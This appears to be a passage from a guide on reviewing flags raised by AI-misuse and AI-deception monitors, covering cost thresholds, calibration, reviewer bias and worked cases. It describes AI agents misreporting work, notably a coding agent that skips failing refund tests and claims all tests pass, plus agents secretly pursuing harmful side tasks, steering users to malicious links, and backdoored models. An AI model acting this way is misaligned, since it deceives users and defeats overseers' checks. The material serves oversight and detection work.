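About 8% of the monitor's flags are real. That is above the 0.4% threshold for review but below the 19% threshold for action, so if the company has to treat all the flags alike, it should review them.

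| Policy | Real cases missed | Harmless users acted against | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on no flags | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Act on every flag | 10 | about 1,000 | 0 | about 60,000 |
| Review every flag | 28 | 50 | about 1,090 | about 31,600 |

With review, misses account for 28,000 of the 31,600 units of cost, and the reviewers' time for only about 1,100. A company with these costs would save more by improving its monitor and its reviewers than by cutting the reviewers' hours.

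The 8% is an average, and individual flags differ from it. Suppose the monitor's 60 highest-scoring flags include 40 real cases. Reviewing those 60 would cost about 8,100 units, almost all of it from the eight real cases the reviewer would miss, while acting on them at once would cost 1,000. Now suppose the 500 lowest-scoring flags include one real case. Reviewing them would cost about 1,950 units, while dismissing them unread would cost 1,000. A company that can trust its monitor's scores therefore saves money by acting on the highest-scoring flags at once, dismissing the lowest-scoring ones unread, and having reviewers read mostly those in between.

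### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the thresholds and the totals.

| Assumption | Review pays above | Acting beats review above | Cost: review every flag | Cost: act on every flag | Cost: act on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.4% | 19% | 31,600 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| A miss costs 100 | 4.2% | 69% | 6,400 | 51,000 | 10,000 |
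| A miss costs 10,000 | 0.04% | 2.3% | 283,600 | 150,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 real cases per million | 0.4% | 19% | 6,300 | 51,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 real cases per million | 0.4% | 19% | 284,400 | 150,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reviewer confirms 60% of real cases | 0.6% | 10% | 49,600 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Reviewer confirms 95% of real cases | 0.4% | 48% | 18,100 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Reviewer confirms 20% of harmless cases | 1.4% | 16% | 39,100 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
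| A review costs 10 | 1.6% | 15% | 41,400 | 60,000 | 100,000 |

The cost of a miss matters most. If it is ten times higher, both limits fall by roughly a factor of ten, and acting on every flag without review becomes the policy with the lowest cost. As the previous section showed, this is also the figure people know least about, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With everything else fixed, reviewing every flag has the lowest cost of the three policies as long as a miss costs between about 50 and 2,600 units. Because that range is wide, a company can often settle on review without agreeing on an exact figure.

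The base rate affects the totals just as much, but it doesn't change the thresholds. When real cases become more common, more flags cross the same thresholds. Review remains the cheapest policy when there are between about 5 and 260 real cases per million.

Reviewer quality affects the total cost more than it affects which policy is best. The company would save about 13,500 units if its reviewer confirmed 95% of real cases instead of 80%, but review would still cost less than acting on every flag unless she confirmed fewer than half of real cases. Her rates strongly affect the upper limit, though, so the company needs to measure them, as a later section describes. Review time has little effect here. Even if each review cost ten times as much, the total would rise by less than a third.

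### Why a company may still insist on review

A company could conclude from the table that it should ban some users automatically. In the row with 1,000 real cases per million, it would catch 180 more offenders than it would with review, but it would also act against about 950 more harmless people. By the formula, that trade is worth making. The harmless people would probably disagree, and they had no say in the costs assigned to each error. Adding up costs also ignores how they fall on individuals, and a company may decide that it owes everyone it accuses a human review of the evidence, even when review raises the total cost.

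Acting at once also has a practical problem, because the case for it depends on a correct *p*, and monitors can be badly wrong about a whole class of conversations. Software that mistakes fiction for planning may ban thousands of novelists before anybody notices, whereas a reviewer's mistake in one case harms only one novelist. Review also produces the confirmed and rejected cases that the company needs to check the monitor. If the company stops reviewing high-scoring flags, it soon loses its evidence that those flags deserve automatic action.

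Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

While a flag waits for review, the company can place a temporary limit on a probable attacker, like the one suggested earlier for suspected cyber abuse. Such a limit has a much lower C_FP than a ban and so a lower threshold, and a person can still decide on the ban. The company can also have a second person read the high-scoring cases that the first reviewer clears. A reviewer who caught every real case would raise the upper limit in the example to about 98%, so much of the argument for automatic action depends on reviewers missing real cases.

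### When nobody can agree on the costs

Many organisations will never agree on how much harm a missed attack or a wrongful ban does. They can still set thresholds in other ways, but each way implies some assumption about that harm.

One way to set a threshold is to cap the false-positive rate. Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose this for software that detects AI-written text in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, and call it a policy cap. An institution first chooses the highest rate of false accusations it will accept, then works out the cut-off score that keeps the detector within that rate (Chicago Booth, *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use*). Of the tools Jabarian and Imas tested, only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy.

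Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that an institution can choose this rate honestly only before it sees any cases. Once a particular person stands accused, everyone can see whom a stricter or looser limit would spare. They also show that, at the same false-positive rate, the share of flagged people who are innocent depends on how common rule-breaking is. In their example, a conference receives 20,000 papers and uses a detector that catches 80% of rule-breakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 5% of authors broke the rules, it flags 800 of them and 190 innocent authors. If 1% did, it flags 160 rule-breakers and 198 innocent authors. A cap should therefore come with an estimate of how many people it will affect. In the running example, even a 0.5% cap would allow about 5,000 harmless conversations to be flagged, against at most 100 real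 cases.

The detector's default setting is not a neutral choice either. According to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief on the same research, Jabarian and Imas also tested thresholds that maximise the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. That gives one percentage point of each rate the same weight. With a base rate *b*, it minimises total cost only if

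C_FN / C_FP = (1 − *b*) / *b*

At a base rate of 50%, this means the two errors are equally bad. At the running example's base rate of 0.01%, it means a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, and few companies would say they believe that about an account ban.

Another approach is to fix the amount of review. The company ranks its flags by score, and its staff read from the top until they run out of time. This is simple and keeps the queue under control, which matters because overloaded reviewers make more mistakes. The point where they stop also gives an indirect check on staffing. Suppose reviewers have time only for cases with a probability above 5%. With the costs in the running example, reviewing the next case would save about 37 units and cost 1, so either the company has too few reviewers or it does not believe the costs it has assigned.

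A system allowed to flag more honest sessions for review does not always catch more attacks. When Srivastava and Paul allowed their system to flag 1% of honest sessions, it caught 26% of the attacks. It caught 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. They also warn against setting a separate limit for each detector, because a session needs to trip only one of them to be sent to review. Their seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of honest traffic, together sent 47% of it to review, so the company has to apply the limit to the combined decision.

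A company can also set a separate threshold for each measure, so it doesn't need a single estimate of harm for every wrong action from a warning to a police visit. In the previous section's invented figures, a wrong ban did 1 unit of harm and a ban in a real case prevented 5, so a ban is justified when the probability that the case is real is above 1/6, or about 17%. A wrong referral did 20 units of harm and a referral in a real case prevented 10, so the threshold for a referral is 67%. Those thresholds compare each measure with doing nothing. Compared with a ban, a referral prevents 5 more units of harm in a real case and does 19 more to a harmless user, so it is the better choice only above 19/24, or about 79%.

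Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend a similar approach for academic publishing. Their steps are no action, a request for clarification, a request for disclosure, a human integrity review, and a sanction. Each step requires stronger evidence than the last, and a detector's report alone is never enough for a sanction. An AI company might similarly let a score alone trigger a warning but require other evidence for a referral. Some languages may also need separate thresholds, for reasons discussed later.

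### Turning monitor scores into probabilities

All the formulas work only if *p* is a real probability. A monitor is well calibrated if about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% are real, about 60% of those it scores at 60%, and so on. Many monitors are not well calibrated, and a company that puts their raw scores into the formulas will get the wrong answer.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. All six were overconfident. Hu measured this with expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. The error ranged from about 13 percentage points for the best model to 37 for the worst.

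A simple correction called temperature scaling removed most of the problem. It converts a score *p* into log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), divides that by a number called the temperature and converts the result back. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. At a temperature of 4, for example, a score of 99% becomes 76% and 1% becomes 24%. Hu found the best temperature for each model on half the items and tested it on the other half, where the calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.

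The correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so it does not help a monitor tell real cases from harmless ones. It also leaves every score on the same side of 50%, which is why Hu's models made the same decisions before and after it. A company with thresholds of 0.4% and 19% would make different decisions, because the correction would move many low scores above those thresholds.

Even a corrected score may be far too high in practice, because about half of Hu's items were harmful. When the base rate is different, the company has to adjust the odds:

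new odds = old odds × (odds of a real case in deployment / odds of a real case in the test)

A corrected score of 76% on the balanced test is odds of about 3 to 1. In the running example, only one conversation in 10,000 is a real case, so the odds fall to about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%, which is below the 0.4% threshold for review. A conversation would need a corrected score of about 98% to reach that threshold. This calculation assumes that harmless conversations in deployment look like the harmless test items. Test designers often pick items that are hard to classify, so a high score may be stronger evidence in ordinary traffic than the calculation implies. Fitting the correction on the company's own reviewed cases is safer.

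Specialised monitors can have the same fault. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared guard models, which are safety classifiers, and found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at separating safe from unsafe text but gave less reliable probabilities. It also counted the errors that guards made with more than 90% confidence. These errors are especially dangerous in a system with an upper limit because they can lead to action that no person has checked.

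A company can check its monitor by grouping reviewed flags by score and counting how many in each group were real. This works well for high scores but poorly for low ones. Out of 1,000 cases near the 0.4% threshold, only about four should be real, and chance could easily make the count one or eight.

A well-calibrated model can also fail to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. Hu simulated a policy that sends the half of the items with the least confident scores to a reviewer. With Gemma-2-9B, the error rate on the remaining items fell from 17% to 8%. With OLMo-2-7B, which had one of the two lowest calibration errors among the six models, the error rate on the remaining items was still 25%, because its confidence was often as high for wrong answers as for right ones. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful items, and another model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless ones. A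 company that uses one of these models as a monitor has to check how often it misses harmful items and how often it flags harmless ones before adjusting thresholds.

### A triage test on agents that claim false success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) shows what different review thresholds can achieve. Advani looked for false success, in which an AI agent reports that it has finished a task but the records show otherwise. For example, a customer-service agent might tell a traveller that a refund has gone through when the airline's database contains no refund. Some of these reports may be deceptive in the sense used here and others mistakes, since Advani compared the agent's claims with what had happened, not with what the agent itself had registered.

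The main data were 9,876 transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, covering agents from eight model families. Advani trained a small classifier on the words and word pairs in the transcripts, then compared it with the best of several language models acting as judges. Each method ranked the transcripts by how suspicious they seemed and flagged a fixed share of them. Recall is another name for the true-positive rate.

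| Share flagged | Method | Recall (95% interval) | Precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Small classifier | 51% (43–59) | 72% (57–86) |
| 5% | Language-model judge | 6% (3–10) | 56% (22–89) |
| 10% | Small classifier | 72% (63–80) | 50% (40–60) |
| 10% | Language-model judge | 13% (8–17) | 58% (32–79) |

At a 10% flag rate, the judge seems to have better precision than the classifier, but this is almost certainly because they were tested at different base rates. Precision times the flag rate must equal recall times the base rate, and the classifier's figures fit a base rate of about 7%, while the judge's fit about 45%. Advani tested the judges on a smaller set in which about half of the relevant transcripts were false successes. At a 7% base rate, the judge's precision at the same cut-off would be about 10%. Its low recall is a real weakness, which Advani attributes to the judges'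 tendency to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

The classifier's figures also show why a company should compare the review threshold with the precision of the flags it would add, not with the average for the whole queue. Out of 1,000 transcripts, about 70 are false successes. Flagging 5% gives reviewers 50 transcripts, of which 36 are real cases. Flagging 10% adds 50 transcripts and 14 real cases, so precision is 28% among the added flags and 50% across the queue. Flagging 20%, where Advani reports a recall of 89%, adds another 100 transcripts and about 12 real cases, a precision of 12%. If a missed false success costs as much as 20 reviews, a wrong finding costs almost nothing and the reviewer confirms 80% of real cases, the threshold is about 6%, so these 100 transcripts are worth reviewing. The remaining 800 contain about eight real cases,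 or 1%, and are not worth reviewing.

Advani calls the classifier "a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor", because half its flags at the 10% rate are false alarms. For important tasks, Advani recommends checking the agent's claim directly against the database. Where this check is possible, it is better than any score threshold.

### What moving the threshold can and cannot fix

Detectors of AI-written text have the same trade-off as misuse monitors, and researchers have published their results at different thresholds. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran two commercial detectors on 642 academic abstracts and on versions that a language model had rewritten. The table gives their results for papers from 2023 to 2025.

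| Detector | Threshold | Original abstracts flagged | AI rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.4 | 15.8% | 10.5% |
| Pangram | 0.5 | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| Pangram | 0.6 | 14.9% | 13.8% |
| GPTZero | 0.4 | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| GPTZero | 0.5 | 8.9% | 38.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.6 | 8.6% | 38.6% |

Moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 hardly changed anything. Few texts seem to score in that range, so a committee would gain little by debating which of the two to use. Some of the flagged originals may not be false positives, because their authors may have used AI. At a threshold of 0.5, neither detector flagged any originals from 2013 to 2015, before such tools were in general use.

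No threshold could separate the uses of AI that a university allows from those it forbids. Pangram flagged about 80% of the recent abstracts that a model had only polished, which many institutions allow. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI rewrites through a commercial tool designed to disguise machine writing, both detectors missed more than 96% of them. A student who openly used AI to tidy her English would be more likely to be flagged than one who had a model write everything and then hid it. The scores measure traces of AI in the wording, so a university that wants to know who did the thinking needs other evidence, such as drafts. An AI company would have the same problem with a monitor that scores how violent a conversation sounds when reviewers need to know whether the user intends violence.

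### When to reset a threshold

The probability threshold itself changes when the costs or the reviewers' performance change. The costs change when the company adds a measure, when a law creates a duty to report, or when the company decides it had undervalued one of the errors, as OpenAI in effect did when it loosened its referral criteria. A new team of reviewers with different values of *s* and *f* changes both the review threshold and the upper limit.

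More often, the thresholds stay the same but the meaning of the scores changes. A new version of the monitor or a small edit to its instructions can cause this. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt, two of the four models tested changed from mostly over-flagging to mostly under-flagging, or the reverse, on some benchmarks. A change in the material has the same effect. Pangram flagged 2% of recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of recent theology abstracts at the same threshold. A news event that sets off a wave of copycat threats raises the base rate, so the same score stands for a higher probability.

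Advani measured how much worse a monitor performs in a setting it wasn't trained on. The measure was the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen false success above a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would score 50%. A simple linear classifier scored about 85% on new tasks from the same benchmark, but about 70% when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples each of false and true successes from the new setting raised the score to between 79% and 83%. The same additional examples made the more complex classifier behind the triage results worse, so a company should test a monitor after adding examples and before relying on it.

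Collecting fifty real examples can take a while, because at the 8% precision of the running example, reviewers would have to read about 600 flags to find them. All of those examples would have scored above the current threshold, so the company also has to read some conversations that scored below it to find out whether the threshold is too high.

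## Judging a single flagged case

The thresholds in the previous section only work if someone estimates how likely a case is to be real, and for most flags that person is a reviewer. Her estimate depends partly on what she reads first, so a good procedure fixes the order of her work:

1. Read the conversation or transcript itself before the monitor's score, label or explanation.
2. Write down the suspected act in one sentence.
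3. List the innocent explanations that could have produced the same material.
4. Look for evidence that fits one explanation much better than the others.
5. Record a probability that the act took place, with the passages that support it.
6. Open the monitor's score and reasons, and record any change of mind separately.
7. Compare the final probability with the action thresholds and choose a measure.

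A reviewer who writes down the suspected act has a claim she can check and possibly find false, such as "The agent told its user that all tests passed after it had seen three fail." If she starts from a feeling that something is wrong, she can find support for it in almost any long conversation.

The reviewer knows that a monitor flagged the case, so she should start from the chance that a flagged case is real, which is about 8% in the running example. An agent's transcript can run to hundreds of pages, so she may also need help finding the relevant passages. The monitor can mark passages without including its assessment of them. She then reads the task, the agent's final report, the marked passages and the records the report relies on.

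### How well people detect lies

People who rely on their impressions are barely better than chance at telling lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined studies of 24,483 people who judged statements without training or aids. They were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

If the reviewer in the running example did no better, she would confirm about 42 of the 90 real flags and 390 of the 1,000 harmless ones. Her review would add almost no information, because about 10% of the people she acted against would be real offenders, compared with 8% if the company acted on every flag without review.

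These studies may understate what a reviewer can do, since she has a written record and time to check it. Their accuracy figures also depend on the mix of lies and truths. Such experiments nearly always use equal numbers of both. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines this design. If only 10% of the statements were lies, the same people would be right about 60% of the time, because they tend to believe what they hear.

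Experience doesn't seem to help much. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) summarises research in which police officers and other professionals were not significantly better than lay people at detecting deception. Structured methods, such as scoring how much detail a statement contains, can reach about 70% accuracy.

Some common impressions can mislead reviewers when the suspect is an AI agent. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of meta-analyses, found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). Reviewers may therefore suspect a clumsy agent that makes honest mistakes and miss a fluent one that lies. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, showed readers pairs of deceptive answers written by language models. In 78% of the pairs, readers said they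 would be more likely to follow the answer the model had claimed it could defend more firmly. The cues people read as signs of lying also differ between cultures, as a later section explains.

### When the AI's verdict comes first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested how an algorithm's verdict affects accusations. Each of 2,040 people read one statement about a stranger's weekend plans and judged whether it was true. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

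Without an algorithm, people accused 19% of the writers of lying. When everyone saw the algorithm's verdict, they accused 30%. If the verdict was "lie", 40% of the people who were shown it without asking made an accusation, compared with 85% of those who had paid a small fee to see it. The people who asked for the verdict were not much more inclined to accuse in general. In another group, the researchers took requests but withheld the verdict. Those who had asked accused 28% of writers, which was not significantly more than the 21% among those who had not. A reviewer who opens the monitor's verdict because she is unsure may be especially ready to follow it.

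Following the algorithm made sense in this experiment, because it was right 67% of the time and showing everyone its predictions raised their accuracy from 46% to 56%. A reviewer is in a different position, because the monitor has already flagged every case in her queue and is wrong about 92% of them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) points out that von Schenk and colleagues did not tell people how accurate the algorithm was. A company can at least tell its reviewers what share of flags turn out to be correct.

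Loconte and colleagues found instead that people resisted an AI's accusations of deception. Their 373 participants each judged ten statements while seeing verdicts from a fictitious AI classifier, which was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. When the classifier called a statement deceptive, participants moved their own rating towards "truthful" by an average of 19 points on a 100-point scale. When it called a statement truthful, they moved their rating towards "deceptive" by only 5 points.

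The more confident the accusation was, the further participants' answers were from it. The scale explains part of this, because anyone who ignores the AI and answers near the middle is further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But answers did not get significantly further from "truthful" verdicts as confidence rose, so participants seem to have resisted accusations in particular.

Participants who saw the accurate classifier's verdicts would have done better to copy them. Given one lie and one truth at random, the classifier rated the lie as more deceptive 90% of the time, and these participants did so 76% of the time. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, in which people who could adjust or overrule a model with 69% accuracy lowered the accuracy to chance.

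A company therefore can't assume that showing reviewers the verdict will make them harsher or more lenient. In both experiments, people who saw a fairly accurate verdict did worse than the algorithm alone. If reviewers record their own probability estimate before seeing the verdict, the company has an independent judgement to compare with it.

### Revealing information in stages

Forensic laboratories have dealt with the same problem for years. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

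In the best-known real case, the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning had contributed to the mistake. After studying Mayfield's clear print, the examiners began to find its features in the blurred print from Spain.

Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025) recommends a remedy called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner starts with the evidence, before seeing the suspect's material or hearing a theory of the crime. The examiner then receives other information in a planned order, with the most objective and least biasing items first.

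A company could apply this to flags by showing the reviewer the conversation first, then the account's wider history, then any earlier bans or outside reports, and the monitor's verdict last. If the reviewer escalates the case, the senior reviewer should record a probability before reading the first reviewer's. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) discusses knowledge of an earlier decision as one influence on judgment, and cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

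Critics of this approach argue that context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) counters with a mathematical model by William Thompson, in which irrelevant context leads examiners to demand less evidence for a match. This can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. But much of the context in a flagged case is relevant. A user's earlier ban for threats helps a reviewer judge the next threat, unlike a photograph of a murder victim shown to an examiner who is comparing fingerprints. The reviewer should see the ban, and staging only delays it until she has formed a view of the conversation. The delay takes some time, so a company might use the full sequence only where a wrong decision would do serious harm.

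### Four tests for deception by a model

A reviewer who suspects that a model deceived someone can apply four tests in turn.

The reviewer first checks for falsehood by identifying the exact statement and comparing it with the record. A statement can be literally true and still mislead, as when an agent reports that "209 tests pass" without mentioning three that it switched off.

If the statement is false or misleading, the reviewer looks for contrary information that had reached the model, such as a retrieved document, the output of a command or the model's own notes. A log file that the model never opened does not count. A model that reports test results without running any tests did have contrary information, because its own record contains no test run.

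Next, the reviewer looks for concealment. Omission alone is weak evidence, since every summary leaves things out. It is stronger evidence when the agent reports everything else in detail, and stronger still when the agent deleted or changed something that would have revealed the problem. A warning to the user counts in the agent's favour only if it names the gap, for example "I could not run the payment tests" rather than "some edge cases may remain".

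Finally, she checks whether the model was role-playing or following instructions. A user who asks for a villain's dialogue or a deliberately wrong quiz answer is not misled by getting one. If a bank told its assistant to deny that an exit fee exists, the customers were still deceived, but the bank was misusing the model and any action should be aimed at the bank.

Asad and colleagues used similar distinctions to label answers in their experiments. They excluded ordinary errors, open demonstrations of deception, and deceptive plans that a model considered in its reasoning but rejected. For example, a model that writes "I could just say it worked" and then reports the failure has not deceived anyone. When the evidence was insufficient, they labeled the answer as not deceptive.

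They also had models rate how likely their own answers were to be true, a check that a reviewer could use on factual claims. Models often gave their deceptive answers low ratings, even when they saw the answers again without the original instructions. Ratings taken with the original answer separated deceptive from honest answers well. In random pairs of one honest and one deceptive answer, the honest one got the higher rating up to 99% of the time when the researchers had asked for falsehoods, and up to 89% when they had not. The check worked less well on some models that other researchers had trained to give false answers in response to a hidden trigger, because those models rated their false answers as likely to be true. A low rating can therefore support a finding of deception, but a high rating does not rule it out.

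### An agent that declares unfinished work done

Suppose a coding agent has to move a shop's payment code to a new software library and make sure all 212 tests pass. In its final message, the agent reports that the work is complete and all tests pass. The monitor flags the transcript and marks three passages.

The reviewer writes down that the agent is suspected of telling its user that all tests passed when it had registered that some had failed. Then she lists innocent explanations. The agent may have misread the results, or fixed the code after the tests failed. The user may have allowed it to skip some tests. The agent may have reported the failures elsewhere, such as in the description attached to the code. It may also have lost the record of the failures, because software that runs long tasks often replaces an agent's earlier history with a summary.

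The first marked passage shows three failed tests, all for refunds. In the second, the agent notes that the refund tests still fail and that it will skip them so the results look clean. The third shows a new run with 209 passes and three skipped tests. The reviewer finds no permission to skip tests, no later repair and no mention of the failures in the code's description. The final message comes two steps after the agent's note about skipping the tests, with no summary in between.

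The note rules out a misreading, and the other checks rule out most of the remaining explanations. She records a probability of 95%, leaving 5% for something she cannot see, such as an agreement between the user and the agent in an earlier session.

Now suppose the note is missing and the software shortened the agent's history between the two runs. The summary contained only a statement that the tests were in good order. The final message is the same, so it is just as false and could do the shop just as much harm, but the agent may no longer have had any record of the failures. The reviewer might put the probability of deception at 15% and send the case to the engineers who maintain the summarising software.

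In the original version, the monitor's 91% score gives her no reason to change her estimate. The company should tell the user, restore the three tests and check the refund code. It should also search other transcripts from the same model for skipped tests.

### People and a model on the same transcripts

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on how well people judge such transcripts. The researchers gave 1,886 items from nine sources to more than 420 participants and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Most items tested knowledge or reading, but three sets contained transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone, and participants judged whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. For each transcript, the researchers took the majority answer from several people and the model's most common answer from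 20 attempts.

| Set | What the deceptive AI did | People | GPT-5-mini | Answering "suspicious" every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Posed as a tutor while steering the user towards a suspicious link, hidden code or finding an email address | 83.3% | 81.7% | about 64% |
| SHADE-Arena | Completed an assigned task while secretly carrying out a harmful one | 42.2% | 57.8% | about 67% |
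| Web of Lies | Defended wrong answers to factual questions | 73.3% | 81.7% | about 67% |

The last column is calculated from the share of deceptive transcripts in each set. It shows that on SHADE-Arena, both people and the model would have scored higher by calling every transcript suspicious. The human lead on Hidden Agenda is one transcript out of 60, which is too small to mean anything.

The way Xu and colleagues labelled the transcripts may explain some of the errors. In SHADE-Arena, they counted a transcript as harmless if the agent completed its main task but failed at the secret one. Some of those agents may have attempted the secret task, and a participant who noticed the attempt would have been marked wrong. In Hidden Agenda, a different model wrote most of each harmless conversation, which may have made harmless conversations easier to tell from harmful ones.

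People and the model often made different mistakes. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. In SHADE-Arena, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, and the model caught wrong amounts buried in routine operations. A reviewer of agent transcripts should check figures and recipients line by line against the task, or have software do so, because people tended to miss these details.

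Combining the two sets of answers usefully was much harder. Xu and colleagues tried using the model's answer when the model was confident and the human answer otherwise. Across all the task types they tested this on, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. On the deception sets, the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was no guide to whether its answer was correct.

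Splitting the work into parts produced the wrong answer on all 17 deception items in this test. The model divided each item into smaller questions, people answered those where its confidence was low, and the model assembled the final answer. In one item, a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, and none about the tutor's behaviour. A company that wants to divide up a review should therefore write down the suspected act first and make sure every part addresses it.

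Professional reviewers might do better than these participants, who were lay people recruited online and spent about three minutes on each item. The participants also did not see the models' written reasoning, which Xu and colleagues removed because it made deception too easy to spot. Reviewers at AI companies can often read that reasoning, as in the refund example, where a single note settled the case. A larger model than GPT-5-mini might also do better, so the scores are weak evidence of how a trained reviewer compares with a current monitor.

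### Separating the explanations for suspected misuse

A reviewer can rarely verify a user's intentions from a log, but can distinguish five things that are easily confused: intent, capability, fiction, research and professional need.

| Matter | Evidence of misuse | Evidence of a harmless purpose | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | A stated wish to harm, a grievance against the target, preparations in order | A different goal that explains the requests | People vent, joke and exaggerate |
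| Capability | Access to a weapon or system, skills, successful earlier steps | No means, and no attempt to get any | Means can change within days |
| Fiction | Real names, places and dates that the story does not need | Characters, drafts and revisions over time | A person may write stories about something they also plan |
| Research | A narrow interest in carrying out one act | Questions about causes, history or prevention | Researchers sometimes need operational detail |
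| Professional need | A target outside the agreed work, or a refusal to show permission | A contract, a named client and a matching target | Documents can be false |

Reviewers should not treat strong evidence of intent as evidence of capability, or the reverse, because a person can have one without the other. An angry teenager may want to hurt someone but have no means to do it, while a penetration tester has an intruder's skills but no wish to do harm. A request that would give the user a capability they lack deserves more attention than a request for information found in ordinary library books.

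A claim to be a novelist or a security professional is weak evidence, because anyone can type it. The reviewer should look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as months of drafts, and check whether the request fits the claim. A novelist may need to know how guards usually search bags, but seldom needs the arrangements at a real politician's next meeting. Material that looks like fiction can still come from someone dangerous. The scenes of violence that Van Rootselaar described to ChatGPT could have passed for fiction.

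### The councillor case

The user in the first section asked where a city councillor holds public meetings and later asked how thoroughly the guards search bags. The suspected act is planning an attack on the councillor, but the user might instead be a journalist, an event organiser, a novelist, or a resident who wants to bring a large bag.

The reviewer needs to know how much more common each piece of evidence is among real cases than among harmless ones. She can then update the odds:

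new odds = old odds × (share of real cases with this evidence / share of harmless cases with it)

In the running example, there are 90 real flags to about 1,000 harmless ones, so the reviewer starts with odds of 0.09, or a probability of about 8%. Suppose she reads the user's earlier messages and finds a month of anger about the councillor's vote to demolish his building. If she thinks such a grievance is three times as common in real cases as in harmless ones, the odds rise to 0.27, or about 21%. The user also asked which door the councillor leaves by. If that is four times as common in real cases, the odds rise to 1.08, or about 52%.

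With the invented costs from the previous section, a ban is justified if the probability that the case is real is above 17%, and a referral is better than a ban above 79%. The evidence so far supports a ban but not a referral. Because the possible harm is serious, the reviewer escalates the case, and a senior reviewer finds that the user recently asked about buying a gun. If that is five times as common in real cases as in false alarms, the odds rise to 5.4, or a probability of about 84%, and a referral becomes the better choice.

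The final figure is less precise than it looks, because all three ratios are guesses. If each were half as large, the result would be 40% instead of 84%. The pieces of evidence also overlap. A man angry about losing his home might ask which door the councillor uses so he can hand her a petition. His anger makes the question more likely even if he is harmless, so multiplying by the full ratio for both counts some of the evidence twice. Writing the ratios down helps mainly because a colleague can then see which guess the decision depends on and challenge it.

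If the reviewer had instead found a draft novel with an invented councillor and town hall, the probability might fall to 1% or 2%, and she would dismiss the flag.

### Whether to show the monitor's reasons

A monitor's written reasons can help a reviewer notice something she missed, but they can also anchor her, keeping her judgement close to the first answer she sees. Xu and colleagues tested this kind of help on 122 items about which GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

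| Items | People without help | People shown the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 43.5% correct | 60.9% correct |
| Model was wrong | 19.3% correct | 24.6% correct |

The gain in cases where the model was wrong could easily be due to chance. People were only slightly more likely to adopt the model's suggestion when it was right (77% of the time) than when it was wrong (61%). On some kinds of question, they also seemed to settle on the first suggestion and ignore the second, even when the second was correct.

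The explanations helped most when they made checking easier, for example by directing people to the relevant part of a long text. In the deception items where the help worked, the AI in the transcript was malicious, and the suggestion prompted people to look again at behaviour they would otherwise have dismissed. Only 17 of the 122 items involved deception, so this is only weak evidence, but it supports marking passages for the reviewer at the start and withholding the monitor's opinion of them until she has recorded her own.

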